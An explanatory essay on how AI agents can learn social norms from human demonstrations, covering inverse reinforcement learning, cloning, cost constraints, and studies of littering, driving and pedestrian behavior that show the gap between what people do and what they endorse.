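# Learning Social and Ethical Norms from Human Behavior as Constraints for Agents

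## What it means to learn a norm from behavior

Learning a norm from behavior means working out which actions a group permits, requires or forbids by watching what its members do and how they react to one another. People do this whenever they start a new job. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether software agents can pick up local rules, describes a new staff member at a care home who has to find out where to walk without disrupting the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, so the newcomer learns them from colleagues' conduct and occasional reprimands. A robot that carries snacks around the same common room would have to learn them too.

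### Why the task reward leaves norms out

Engineers often train such a robot by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A reward for delivering snacks might add a point for each plate that reaches a table and subtract a little for every second on the way. Under that reward, the best route may run straight through the group watching television, and the best way to collect the snacks is to go to the front of the line. The reward has no term for queues because its designer was thinking only about delivery. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) uses the same case, a robot that could crowd to the front or wait its turn, to show why an agent needs to know a community's queueing norms.

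*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why adding the missing rules by hand fails. Communities class almost every behavior as acceptable or not, so the list would be enormous. Norms differ between groups and can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. People often cannot state their norms in full. Many norms, such as dress codes and greetings, are arbitrary, so a designer cannot derive them by asking what causes harm.

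Even a complete list of considerations would not specify how to weigh them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could write down a reward function for driving well. They point out that people teach young adults to drive by demonstration, and propose teaching machines the same way.

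### Demonstrations, cloning and inferred rewards

Most of the methods use a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot, the residents and the plates are), a set of actions (move, wait, hand over a plate), transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

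A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstrations" only for records that include the actions, and "observations" for records of states alone. A ceiling camera in the care home, for example, records where the staff went, but the robot would still have to work out which motor commands produce the same path.

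Behavioral cloning, the direct way to use demonstrations, trains a model such as a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Its known weakness is drift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that small prediction errors carry the robot into states the demonstrator rarely or never visited, where its predictions get worse and carry it further off. One remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the robot act, asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, and retrains on the answers. Norms make the gap in the data worse because careful staff seldom cut the line, so they seldom demonstrate how to back out after doing so.

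Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would explain the observed behavior, then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast copying how an expert acts with asking why the expert acts that way. The reason for a behavior should carry over better than the behavior itself to a new room with different furniture.

The set of possible reward functions is vast, so a common approach restricts it to a linear form, which Abbeel and Ng write as

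R(s) = w · φ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of known features of state s, each a number between 0 and 1, and w is an unknown list of weights. The feature expectations μ are a list of each feature's discounted total along a demonstration, averaged over demonstrations. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected total reward of any policy is w · μ, with μ computed for that policy.

In the snack line example, suppose the reward has no discount and depends on two features, the minutes taken to reach the counter and the number of people overtaken. The staff wait three minutes and overtake nobody, for totals of (3, 0). A robot that goes straight to the front takes one minute and overtakes two people, for totals of (1, 2). With weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per person overtaken, the staff's behavior scores −0.6 and the robot's −1.8. If training instead produces a robot whose totals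 are also (3, 0), it scores the same as the staff under any weights. This method is called feature matching, and it works without anyone knowing the true weights. Abbeel and Ng also prove an approximate version, in which the total rewards differ by at most ε if the two lists of totals are within a distance ε of each other and the absolute values of the weights sum to no more than 1.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It then finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats these two steps until the margin is small. In their grid-world experiments, the demonstrator was simulated and followed an optimal policy for a hidden reward.

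Matching the behavior does not determine the weights. In the snack line, weights of −0.4 per minute and −0.6 per person also favor waiting, with a score of −1.2 against −1.6 for pushing past. So does any pair of penalties that makes overtaking one person worse than waiting one more minute. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, many different weights produce policies with the same feature totals as the demonstrator. This ambiguity causes no problem until the situation changes. If the same two people would hold the robot up for six minutes instead of two, waiting still scores higher under the original weights (−1.4 against −1.8), but pushing past scores higher under the alternative weights (−1.6 against −2.8).

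The other weakness is that the guarantee depends on the features. Abbeel and Ng show that it weakens in proportion to the size of any part of the true reward that the features cannot express. This is a serious problem for norms, because a designer who never thought about queues will not have included a feature for overtaking in them.

### Norms, preferences, physical limits and laws

A norm is a group's shared standard for which actions are permitted, required or forbidden. A descriptive norm is what most people in the group do in a given situation. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of, and the two can differ. A sanction is a visible response to a breach, such as a rebuke, a honk or a fine. Sanctions can be hard to interpret. Wynn and colleagues note that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule.

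An agent can learn a descriptive norm, which is what people usually do, by counting how often they do it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, set descriptive norms aside for that reason, and leave open how people get from what is usual to what is expected. What is expected usually matters more for a robot that has to respect constraints.

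Tan and Ong also give a good example of how to tell a norm from a personal preference. A visitor in a foreign cafeteria sees someone carry a tray to a return station, but that person may just like returning trays. A second diner leaves their tray on the table, which is evidence against a norm. A third then loudly tells the second off, which is strong evidence for one. The inference works because a desire belongs to one person while a norm applies to everyone in the setting, so watching more people gives more evidence about the norm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) turns this into a criterion, under which an agent identifies norms by looking for collective behavior that individual desires do not explain. To apply it, the agent needs some independent idea of what people want. Otherwise, if every resident sits by the radiator in January, it could infer a norm when they are probably just cold.

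Physical limits can look like norms in a recording. Staff never walk through the wall or the prayer corner, so the demonstrations contain neither path. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by defining norms as backed by observable sanctions rather than physical constraints, so a forbidden move is still possible but is followed by a sanction. A robot with a map can rule out a wall as the reason people avoid the corner, but it still cannot tell whether they avoid it out of respect or because they have no reason to go there.

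A law has an official text that a designer can look up and officials who enforce it, whereas a norm may exist only in how people act and react to others. Many methods do not distinguish between the two. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) list regulations, business guidelines, laws, ethical principles and social norms as sources of constraints, and learn them all from demonstrations in the same way. This is workable as engineering, since a nurse's behavior provides the same kind of evidence whether the nurse is following a hygiene law or a ward custom. But the resulting agent cannot tell which of its constraints it may bend.

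### A rule, a cost or a policy

What the agent ends up with after learning can take three forms.

One form a learned norm can take is an explicit rule, a sentence in a formal language that a person can read and correct. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, write norms in linear temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "at the next step" and "until". In their example, a robot must give a patient care exactly when the patient wants it. The patient signals only now and then, so the robot has to act on the most recent signal. The rule is that whenever the patient gives consent, the robot must provide care until the patient withdraws consent, and whenever the patient withdraws consent, the robot must provide no care until the patient consents again.

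Kasenberg and colleagues used this case to argue against inverse reinforcement learning. In each of 500 trials, a simulated planner that already had the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. The robot that learned a reward from these demonstrations did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 percent of steps, roughly as often as if it had tossed a coin. They explain that the right action depends on a past signal that the present state does not contain. A designer could add the last signal to the state, but they reply that anyone who knows which piece of history to add practically knows the norm already.

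That reply is good, but the experiment supports it less than it appears to. The state included whether the robot had given care on the previous step, so a robot could have obeyed the rule by repeating its last action until a new signal arrived. The learned reward depended only on the state, and in this simulation the next state depended only on the robot's action and chance, so the reward favored the same action in every state. A reward on combinations of state and action could have captured this norm. The argument from memory holds for norms that depend on history the state does not record at all. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their search over logical formulas could find the consent rule in principle but would take a long time.

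A norm can also take the form of a cost, a number that the agent loses when it breaks the norm. In the simplest version the agent maximizes

task reward − λ × cost,

where λ, the trade-off weight, sets how much the norm counts against the task. NormGym uses this form, with a cost of 1 whenever the community sanctions the agent. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) learns constraints of this kind for norms that the environment's reward does not encode, and looks for the smallest set consistent with the demonstrations. "Soft" means that the agent may break the constraint at a price, whereas a hard constraint rules the action out. Softness suits a queue, which a robot carrying a defibrillator ought to jump. It also means that a large enough task reward will buy a breach of any norm in the system, including ones that nobody meant to put up for sale.

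The last form is a policy. An agent learns a norm policy from demonstrations of norm-abiding behavior. The norm then exists only as a tendency to act in certain ways, so it is hard to inspect, but it is easy to obtain because behavioral cloning produces it directly. Noothigattu and colleagues also keep the norm as a policy, though they learn it through inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent switches between this policy and a reward policy, which it learns only by maximizing task reward. Their reason for keeping both is that people may be good at demonstrating what not to do without being good at the task.

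### The choices a designer has to make

For the care home, a designer would have to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. What evidence to collect. Recordings of where staff walk and stand give the descriptive norm. Rebukes, complaints and thanks say more about the injunctive one, but they are rarer and harder to interpret.
2. Whose behavior to learn from. The night shift may cut corners that the day shift does not, and residents may have views that neither shift acts on. In robotics the demonstrator need not be a person at all. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also allows for an existing control program, historical data or a mixture of experts, and a program that follows a known rule is a far more consistent teacher than a nurse at the end of a shift.
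3. How to infer the norm. The designer can clone the behavior, estimate a reward or a cost, or search for an explicit rule, and each brings its own assumptions about what the state and the features must contain.
4. How to combine the norm with the task reward. A cost needs a value for λ. A separate norm policy needs some way to decide when it should take over. Another approach penalizes the robot for acting in ways that a model of human behavior makes unlikely.
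5. How to test the result. The test has to include situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and it has to count finished deliveries as well as breaches, because a robot that never leaves its charging station will not jump the line.

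## The gap between what people do and what they endorse

A designer who records the staff of a care home can see what they do but has to infer what they approve of. The inference is often right, since people mostly do what they think they should. When it is wrong, a robot trained on the recordings learns the staff's bad habits along with their good ones. Social psychologists were measuring this gap between behavior and approval long before anyone tried to train robots on demonstrations, including in a well-known experiment in a hospital parking garage.

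### Littering in a parking garage

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) watched 139 people return to their cars in a garage. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. On the way to the car, each person passed an assistant who either dropped a handbill in plain view or just walked by. Each person then found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. The garage had no trash cans, so people could either take the handbill with them or drop it on the floor.

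In the littered garage 41 percent of people dropped their handbill, against 11 percent in the clean one. Seeing the assistant litter, rather than just walk by, raised the rate from 32 to 54 percent in the littered garage and lowered it from 14 to 6 percent in the clean one. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Cialdini and colleagues argue that seeing someone drop paper makes people look at the floor, where they can see what most people do there.

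The researchers got the idea for a later experiment one day when the wind blew the litter into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered. They repeated the study with 127 people and a heavily littered floor, but for some of them swept the litter into three piles. Among people who saw the assistant drop a handbill, 45 percent littered when the litter was scattered and 18 percent when it was in piles. The amount of litter was the same, but the piles showed that somebody disapproved of it.

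Later work mostly supports the distinction between the two kinds of norm. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while drawing it to what people commonly do had a much less general effect. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, found in three experiments with 552 adults that people followed the norm against littering only when their attention had been drawn to it. The finding that a single conspicuous piece of litter reduces littering has held up less well. Cialdini and colleagues found that a watermelon rind in a women's dormitory cut littering from 10.7 percent to 3.6 percent. According to FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, a 2021 replication confirmed the effect of clean and dirty settings but found that even one piece of litter can lead people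 to litter.

This complicates learning norms from demonstrations. Americans widely disapproved of littering throughout, yet between 6 and 54 percent of people littered, depending on the state of the floor and what they had just seen. A robot that cloned the behavior of people in the dirty garage would learn to drop paper about 41 percent of the time.

### Norms as conditional preferences

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain what happened in the garage. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she treats a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on two conditions. The first is that they expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation). The second is that they believe enough other people think they ought to follow it, and might punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). If either expectation fails, many people will stop following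 the rule, even if they still think it is a good one. In these terms, a floor covered in litter weakens the empirical expectation, and sweeping the litter into piles strengthens the normative one.

Tan and Ong mention Bicchieri's view alongside two others, on which norms are social practices or commonly held attitudes about what people should do. The choice of view affects what counts as evidence. Recordings of conduct show a practice directly but give only indirect evidence of an attitude. On Bicchieri's view, a learner has to find out what people expect of one another, which recordings show only in part.

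On her view, if half the ward starts to jump the snack line, people who are willing to wait only if others do will stop waiting too. The designer also has to decide, then, between a robot that learns this condition along with the rule, and so will help the line collapse, and one that waits regardless and may never reach the counter.

### What drivers do and what they expect others to think

Driving is a good place to measure the gap because surveys cover both what drivers do and what they endorse. In the summer of 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, surveyed 2,699 American drivers (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*). Drivers said whether people important to them would approve of various practices, and how often they had done each one in the past 30 days.

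| Practice | Expect disapproval | Did it at least once | Did it fairly often or regularly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Reading a text or email on a phone | 94% | 38% | 5% |
| Holding a phone and talking | 85% | 32% | 4% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 95% | 28% | 2% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 98% | 20% | 1% |
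| Driving after possibly drinking over the legal limit | 97% | 7% | Under 1% |

The disapproval column measures something close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, the belief that others think one should not do something, rather than drivers' own views. For phones, Zhang and Steinbach also report a measure closer to drivers' own views: 83 percent support a law against holding a phone and talking while driving. Since 32 percent had done this in the past month, at least 15 percent of drivers must both support the ban and have done what it would forbid. An older edition of the survey asked drivers more directly for their own view. Claims Journal (2015) reported that 73 percent called running red lights completely unacceptable and 36 percent admitted to doing it.

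One reason for the gap is temptation. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 58 drivers and surveyed more than 16,000. Drivers described speeding to save time and for the satisfaction of controlling the car and showing skill, and some sped up because they were bored. Habit is another reason. The researchers sorted drivers into five groups by attitude. One group, about 23 percent of the total, treated speeding as routine, and habit and convenience often outweighed their concern about risk or the police.

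Weak enforcement is another reason, but it explains only part of the gap. Drivers in the focus groups and survey typically thought that police would act only at 10 to 12 mph over the limit, and many set their speed accordingly. This explains why people drive 9 mph over the limit, but not why they drive 15 over on a freeway. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 62 percent of drivers thought police were likely to catch someone doing that, a higher share than for any other practice except drunk driving.

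People can also be wrong about what others approve of. Suppose every nurse on a ward privately dislikes discussing residents' health in front of them, but assumes that the others don't mind. Nobody objects, everyone takes the silence as approval, and the practice continues. A recording of the ward would show a common practice with no sanctions, just as it would if the practice were permitted. This is a less likely explanation for fast driving, since five drivers in six already expect the people important to them to disapprove. But those people are usually not the other drivers on the road. Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers often saw going slower than the surrounding traffic as a problem, so a driver who expects complaints at home about speeding may still expect other drivers to honk if they keep to the limit.

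Beliefs about what others do probably matter too. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 91 percent said that drivers in their neighborhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes, and people who thought risky driving was common were more likely to report driving that way themselves. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which seeing others break a rule weakens the reason to follow it. The correlation could also arise because people who speed prefer to believe that others do too.

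### What an agent would learn from these drivers

Suppose an engineer trains a self-driving car on recordings of these drivers by behavioral cloning. The survey counts drivers but the car learns from trips, so the numbers need converting. Assume that "regularly" means half of a driver's freeway trips, "fairly often" a quarter, "a few times" a tenth and "just once" one in forty, and that everyone makes the same number of trips. The share of trips at 15 mph over the limit is then

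0.042 × 0.5 + 0.089 × 0.25 + 0.271 × 0.1 + 0.075 × 0.025 ≈ 0.07.

A policy that samples actions in the proportions it learned would speed on about 7 percent of trips. If the engineer had the car always take the most common action instead, it would never speed on a typical trip. But cloning works situation by situation, so the car would always commit a violation wherever most drivers do. On an empty stretch of road where 60 percent of drivers go 15 over the limit, it would do so every time.

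Inverse reinforcement learning runs into the same ambiguity as in the snack line, where different weights fit the same behavior. A common model assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this means that

log(odds of speeding) = benefit of speeding − cost of breaking the norm.

If drivers speed on 7 percent of trips, the left side is about −2.6. A benefit of 1 and a cost of 3.6 fit the recordings as well as a benefit of 3 and a cost of 5.6, so we can't tell from the recordings whether drivers have a mild norm and a mild temptation or a strict norm and a strong temptation. Suppose a passenger is late for a flight, which triples the benefit. The model predicts speeding on 35 percent of such trips with the first pair of numbers and 97 percent with the second. Neither percentage shows whether drivers think a late passenger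 justifies speeding.

An agent that judges practices by how common they are can even rank them in the wrong order. More drivers admit to reading texts than to holding a phone and talking, so the agent would treat reading texts as more acceptable. But 94 percent of drivers expect disapproval of reading texts, compared with 85 percent for talking. More drivers also call reading texts very or extremely dangerous (91 percent, compared with 69 percent for talking).

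### Deriving an "ought" from an "is"

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson object more basically to "mimetic" alignment, their term for learning ethics by imitation. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), they argue that an agent cannot work out what it should do from facts about human behavior alone, because it also needs an ethical principle from another source. For example, an agent might observe that drivers speed in certain conditions and infer that its car may speed in them too. That inference depends on the premise that whatever drivers commonly do is permissible, which watching more drivers will not establish. They prefer "anchored" alignment, in which designers start from principles they can justify independently and use observation to find the facts needed to apply them.

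The survey supports them on one point, since the drivers' own answers show that the extra premise is false. But their objection applies to approval as well as conduct, because the 83 percent support for a ban on holding a phone is also a fact about drivers. Asking people what they approve of gives a better estimate of the group's norm, but it does not show that the norm is good or that an agent should follow it.

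Inferring a group's norm from its conduct and deciding what the robot should do about that norm are best treated as separate steps. The first is an empirical inference, which more or better evidence can improve. The second needs a principle. For most norms in a care home, an easy one is that a visitor ought to respect harmless local customs, such as who may change the television channel. That principle does not cover the nurses' habit of discussing residents' health in front of them, and it would not even if every nurse sincerely approved of the habit.

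A defender of imitation can reply that behavior shows which norms people can live by, while stated views are often idealized. For example, Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers generally thought speed limits were appropriate but didn't think it necessary to follow them strictly. Many people in the focus groups accepted driving about 10 mph over the limit, and 49 percent of respondents to the national survey agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. A car that had learned only the posted limit would annoy the drivers behind it and might put them at risk.

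This reply is right that official rules can differ from the working norm. But it gives much weaker support to the claim that conduct is a better guide than stated views, because Steinbach and colleagues learned about the tolerance for speeding by talking to drivers, who readily described a norm looser than the law when asked about particular situations. The tolerance also has limits that we could miss if we looked only at whether people generally speed. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 90 percent expected disapproval of driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street, although 37 percent had done it in the past month.

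The reply doesn't work for phones either. Holding a phone and talking is fairly common, but most drivers want to ban it, so its frequency is poor evidence of a working norm that permits it. Even the answer of the 49 percent who favor the flow of traffic should be read with some caution. Steinbach and colleagues list the claim that speeding is safer than obeying the limit among the ways drivers justify their own speeding. Some of the 49 percent may have a sound view about traffic, but others may be excusing their own speeding.

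### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Designers who collect people's judgments have to decide what to ask. They might ask people to label facts, such as whether the robot overtook anyone, and then apply the rule automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it makes the resulting judgments too strict.

The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Online workers labeled 2,000 images or texts for each code. One group only said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a worker said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the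 item violated the code. Another group saw the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labeled each item.

Workers' answers implied fewer violations when the researchers asked about violations than when they asked about facts. On average, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed between the two groups by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. In the meal setting, the two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8 percent of the images, and to 63 percent of the images on which the fact labelers often disagreed with one another.

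Part of this could be arithmetic, because a yes to any one of three features is enough to count an item as a violation. If a worker wrongly says yes to each feature 5 percent of the time, an item with none of the features has a 1 − 0.95³, or roughly 14 percent, chance of being counted as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that people who saw the rule were less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which is evidence that arithmetic isn't the only cause. But someone who has just said that a meal breaks no rule has a reason not to tick "high sugar content", which could bias that comparison.

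Missing context does not explain the difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group context for the labels, such as telling them to consider whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, but did not show them the rule. In all four settings, this group's labels still differed significantly from direct judgments of whether the rule was violated.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on both sets of labels. In every setting, models trained on factual labels predicted violations more often than human judges found them. They were also clearly worse at predicting human judgments than models trained on those judgments. The loss in performance was at least as large as the loss from changes engineers usually worry about, such as noisier labels or a smaller dataset.

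These participants labeled images and texts rather than demonstrating behavior. But designers of a care-home robot might be tempted to take the same shortcut, because a camera can easily count how many people the robot overtook. A resident who has stepped aside to chat would count as overtaken, so a robot with a fixed penalty for overtaking would wait behind her indefinitely. Applying a rule to factual labels tends to find breaches where people would see none, which is the opposite of learning from conduct and its tendency to excuse common breaches.

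### What the remedies cost

No one seems to have tested the possible remedies against each other, so for now a designer has to compare them by what they require and what problems they might cause.

The easiest fix is to filter the demonstrations and train only on the good ones. If 7 percent of trips contain speeding and a filter catches four out of five of them, about 1.5 percent of the remaining trips contain speeding. Filtering out whole drivers discards far more data, because removing everyone who went 15 over the limit in the past month would remove 48 percent of drivers. The main difficulty is that filtering requires already knowing the norm, which is possible for a posted speed limit but not for an unwritten rule about snacks. A crude filter also deletes justified exceptions. If it removes every recording of someone skipping the line, it also removes the nurse who ran to the front because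 a resident was choking, and the robot gets no example of the norm giving way in an emergency.

Adding approval judgments avoids some of this, because people can judge the nurse's case for themselves. But collecting them takes a lot of labor. Balagopalan and colleagues needed 40,000 judgments of violation for each of their four simple codes. A designer could save money by asking several people only about disputed cases, since in most of the settings the two kinds of label differed most on those cases. The judgments can still be idealized, and they depend on whom the designer asks.

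A designer who collects both kinds of evidence has to keep them separate. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) did this in a simulation based on records from a neurological center. The simulated agents estimated what doctors tended to do from the tendencies that other agents reported. They learned what doctors should do by updating their belief in each rule on a list of candidates. The agents came to believe in two real clinical protocols and did not develop strong belief in any invalid rule, though the list also included 30 control rules. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already put the correct rules on the list.

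People can also tell the agent the norm directly. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that turns sentences into a record with separate entries for the behavior, the context, how common the behavior is, and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The system uses "People never eat on the bus" to fill in how common the behavior is and "You should not eat on the bus" to fill in its normative status. It can therefore record that cheating is both common and impermissible, which a policy cloned from conduct cannot represent.

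To combine statements from different people, Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for weighing evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose one nurse tells the robot that changing the channel without asking is impermissible, and the designer gives her statement a weight of 0.8, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. Another nurse says it is optional, and that statement gets a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. The method multiplies the weights, discards the part where the statements conflict (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is 0.62 for impermissible, 0.23 for optional and 0.15 still uncommitted. The robot would lean toward asking first and keep a record of how much doubt remains.

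Teaching norms in language takes little effort when people can put them into words. The main limit is that they often cannot, as Wynn and colleagues point out. The records are also quite simple. In Olson and Forbus's system, the context is a location, such as a bus, so the record has no obvious place for a rule that depends on earlier events, such as the patient's consent in Kasenberg and colleagues' example. Teachers may also describe how they would like the ward to run, in which case the robot learns that ideal instead of the actual practice.

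The remaining option is to let stated principles override whatever the agent has learned. One of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's principles is generalization, which requires that the reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A driver who runs a red light to save a minute relies on other drivers to stop at theirs. If everyone in a hurry ran red lights, intersections would jam and nobody would save time. The principle therefore rules out running the light, however many drivers do it, and observation is needed only to confirm what would happen at the intersection.

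This guards against bad customs better than the other remedies, because widespread approval does not change the result. It requires more work from the designer, who has to choose the principles, defend them and write them precisely enough for a program to apply. A mistaken principle would override good norms as readily as bad ones. Principles also do not settle most small customs. Generalization can rule out pushing to the front of the snack line, but it cannot determine whether the line forms to the left or the right of the counter, so the robot still has to learn that by watching the residents.

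## Choosing whose behavior to learn from

Watching the residents will not tell the robot what to do if they do different things. Suppose that when two people meet in the hallway, 60 percent of residents step half a meter to their right and 40 percent step half a meter to their left. A model trained to minimize its average squared error, which is a common way to clone movements, predicts the mean:

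0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 m to the right.

No resident takes this path, and a robot that took it would meet people almost head-on.

A model can avoid this by predicting the probability of each side instead of an average position. The designer then has to decide how the robot should use those probabilities. Two people pass cleanly if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If the robot copies the 60/40 mix at random and residents don't react to it, it gets in their way 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If it always steps to the right, this falls to 40 percent. If the split came from two wings of the building, with everyone in the east wing stepping right and everyone in the west wing stepping left, the robot could do much better just by knowing which wing it was in.

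The designer therefore needs to know how much of the variation in behavior is between groups and how much is within them. The split differs a lot from one behavior to another.

### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

How often pedestrians cross on red varies greatly by location. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three crossings in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. People crossed against the light in 41.9 percent of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1 percent of 1,631 in Nagoya. These figures include people who reached the curb on green and had no chance to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3 percent crossed on red in Strasbourg and 5.7 percent in Nagoya.

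Pooling the recordings would hide this difference between the cities. About 30 percent of all the crossings were on red, a rate that fits neither city. That figure also depends on how many people the researchers filmed in each place, and it would have been 22 percent if they had filmed equal numbers. Knowing the city is far more useful. A robot that predicted that everyone who arrived on red would cross in Strasbourg and wait in Nagoya would be right 76 percent of the time in Strasbourg and 94 percent in Nagoya.

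The city was one of several factors associated with crossing on red. In the combined data, men did so more often than women (40.6 against 25.7 percent), people in their twenties more often than other ages, and everyone less often on wider roads. In an earlier study, Pelé and colleagues had found that pedestrians crossing alone did so on red 67 percent of the time in France and 6.9 percent in Japan, well above the rates with other people around. They attribute the difference between the countries to culture, but they compared only two cities and say that confirming this would take more sites in both countries and elsewhere.

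### Sharing onions in a kitchen game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, found a much smaller difference between groups. They argue that an AI system should learn values from the community it works in, as a child does, instead of following one universal code. To try this out, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist.

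Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking against the clock. Each chef earns 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, which helps the other chef but takes time away from making soup. Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program. When it played on the right, the program called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

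In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28) and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). The difference was statistically significant in this round only. In round 2, the program helped a randomly chosen half of the participants. In round 3, those participants shared roughly twice as much as in round 1, while the others hardly changed.

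Oliveira and colleagues contrast this approach with the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Those answers are stated choices, and almost no driver will ever face such a crash, so there is little actual behavior to compare them with. The onion players actually gave up time when they shared, but only a few seconds. Their pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered, and the researchers acknowledge that the gap between the groups might change if sharing cost money.

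The researchers then trained agents on the round 1 recordings. They cut these into 2,958 demonstrations, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it in a pot or on the bridge. Players shared the onion in 476 of them. For each group, the researchers estimated a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. A neural network computed the reward from 18 numbers describing the game, such as the agent's distance from the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. Training alternated between finding a policy and adjusting the reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but each adjustment raised the reward of states that people had visited more often than the policy did.

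On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in that learned from White participants. This value was 1 when the researchers trained only on demonstrations with sharing, and 0 when they trained only on those without.

They tested the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training. They divided the average reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. This ratio was higher in every layout for the reward learned from Latino participants. Comparing these ratios is a weaker test than counting shared onions because it measures how strongly the reward favors sharing rather than what the agent does.

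The other test used a new task in which the agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at each step, and occasionally the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units while the other receives 2. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", kept the learned values, and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent that used the reward learned from Latino participants donated more.

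This result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers matched the features by hand, and an agent that gets 0.27 when the other agent has money has more reason to donate than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether Latino and White participants would differ in it. They also cite research in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local custom of gift-giving, which suggests that generosity in one setting may not carry over to another.

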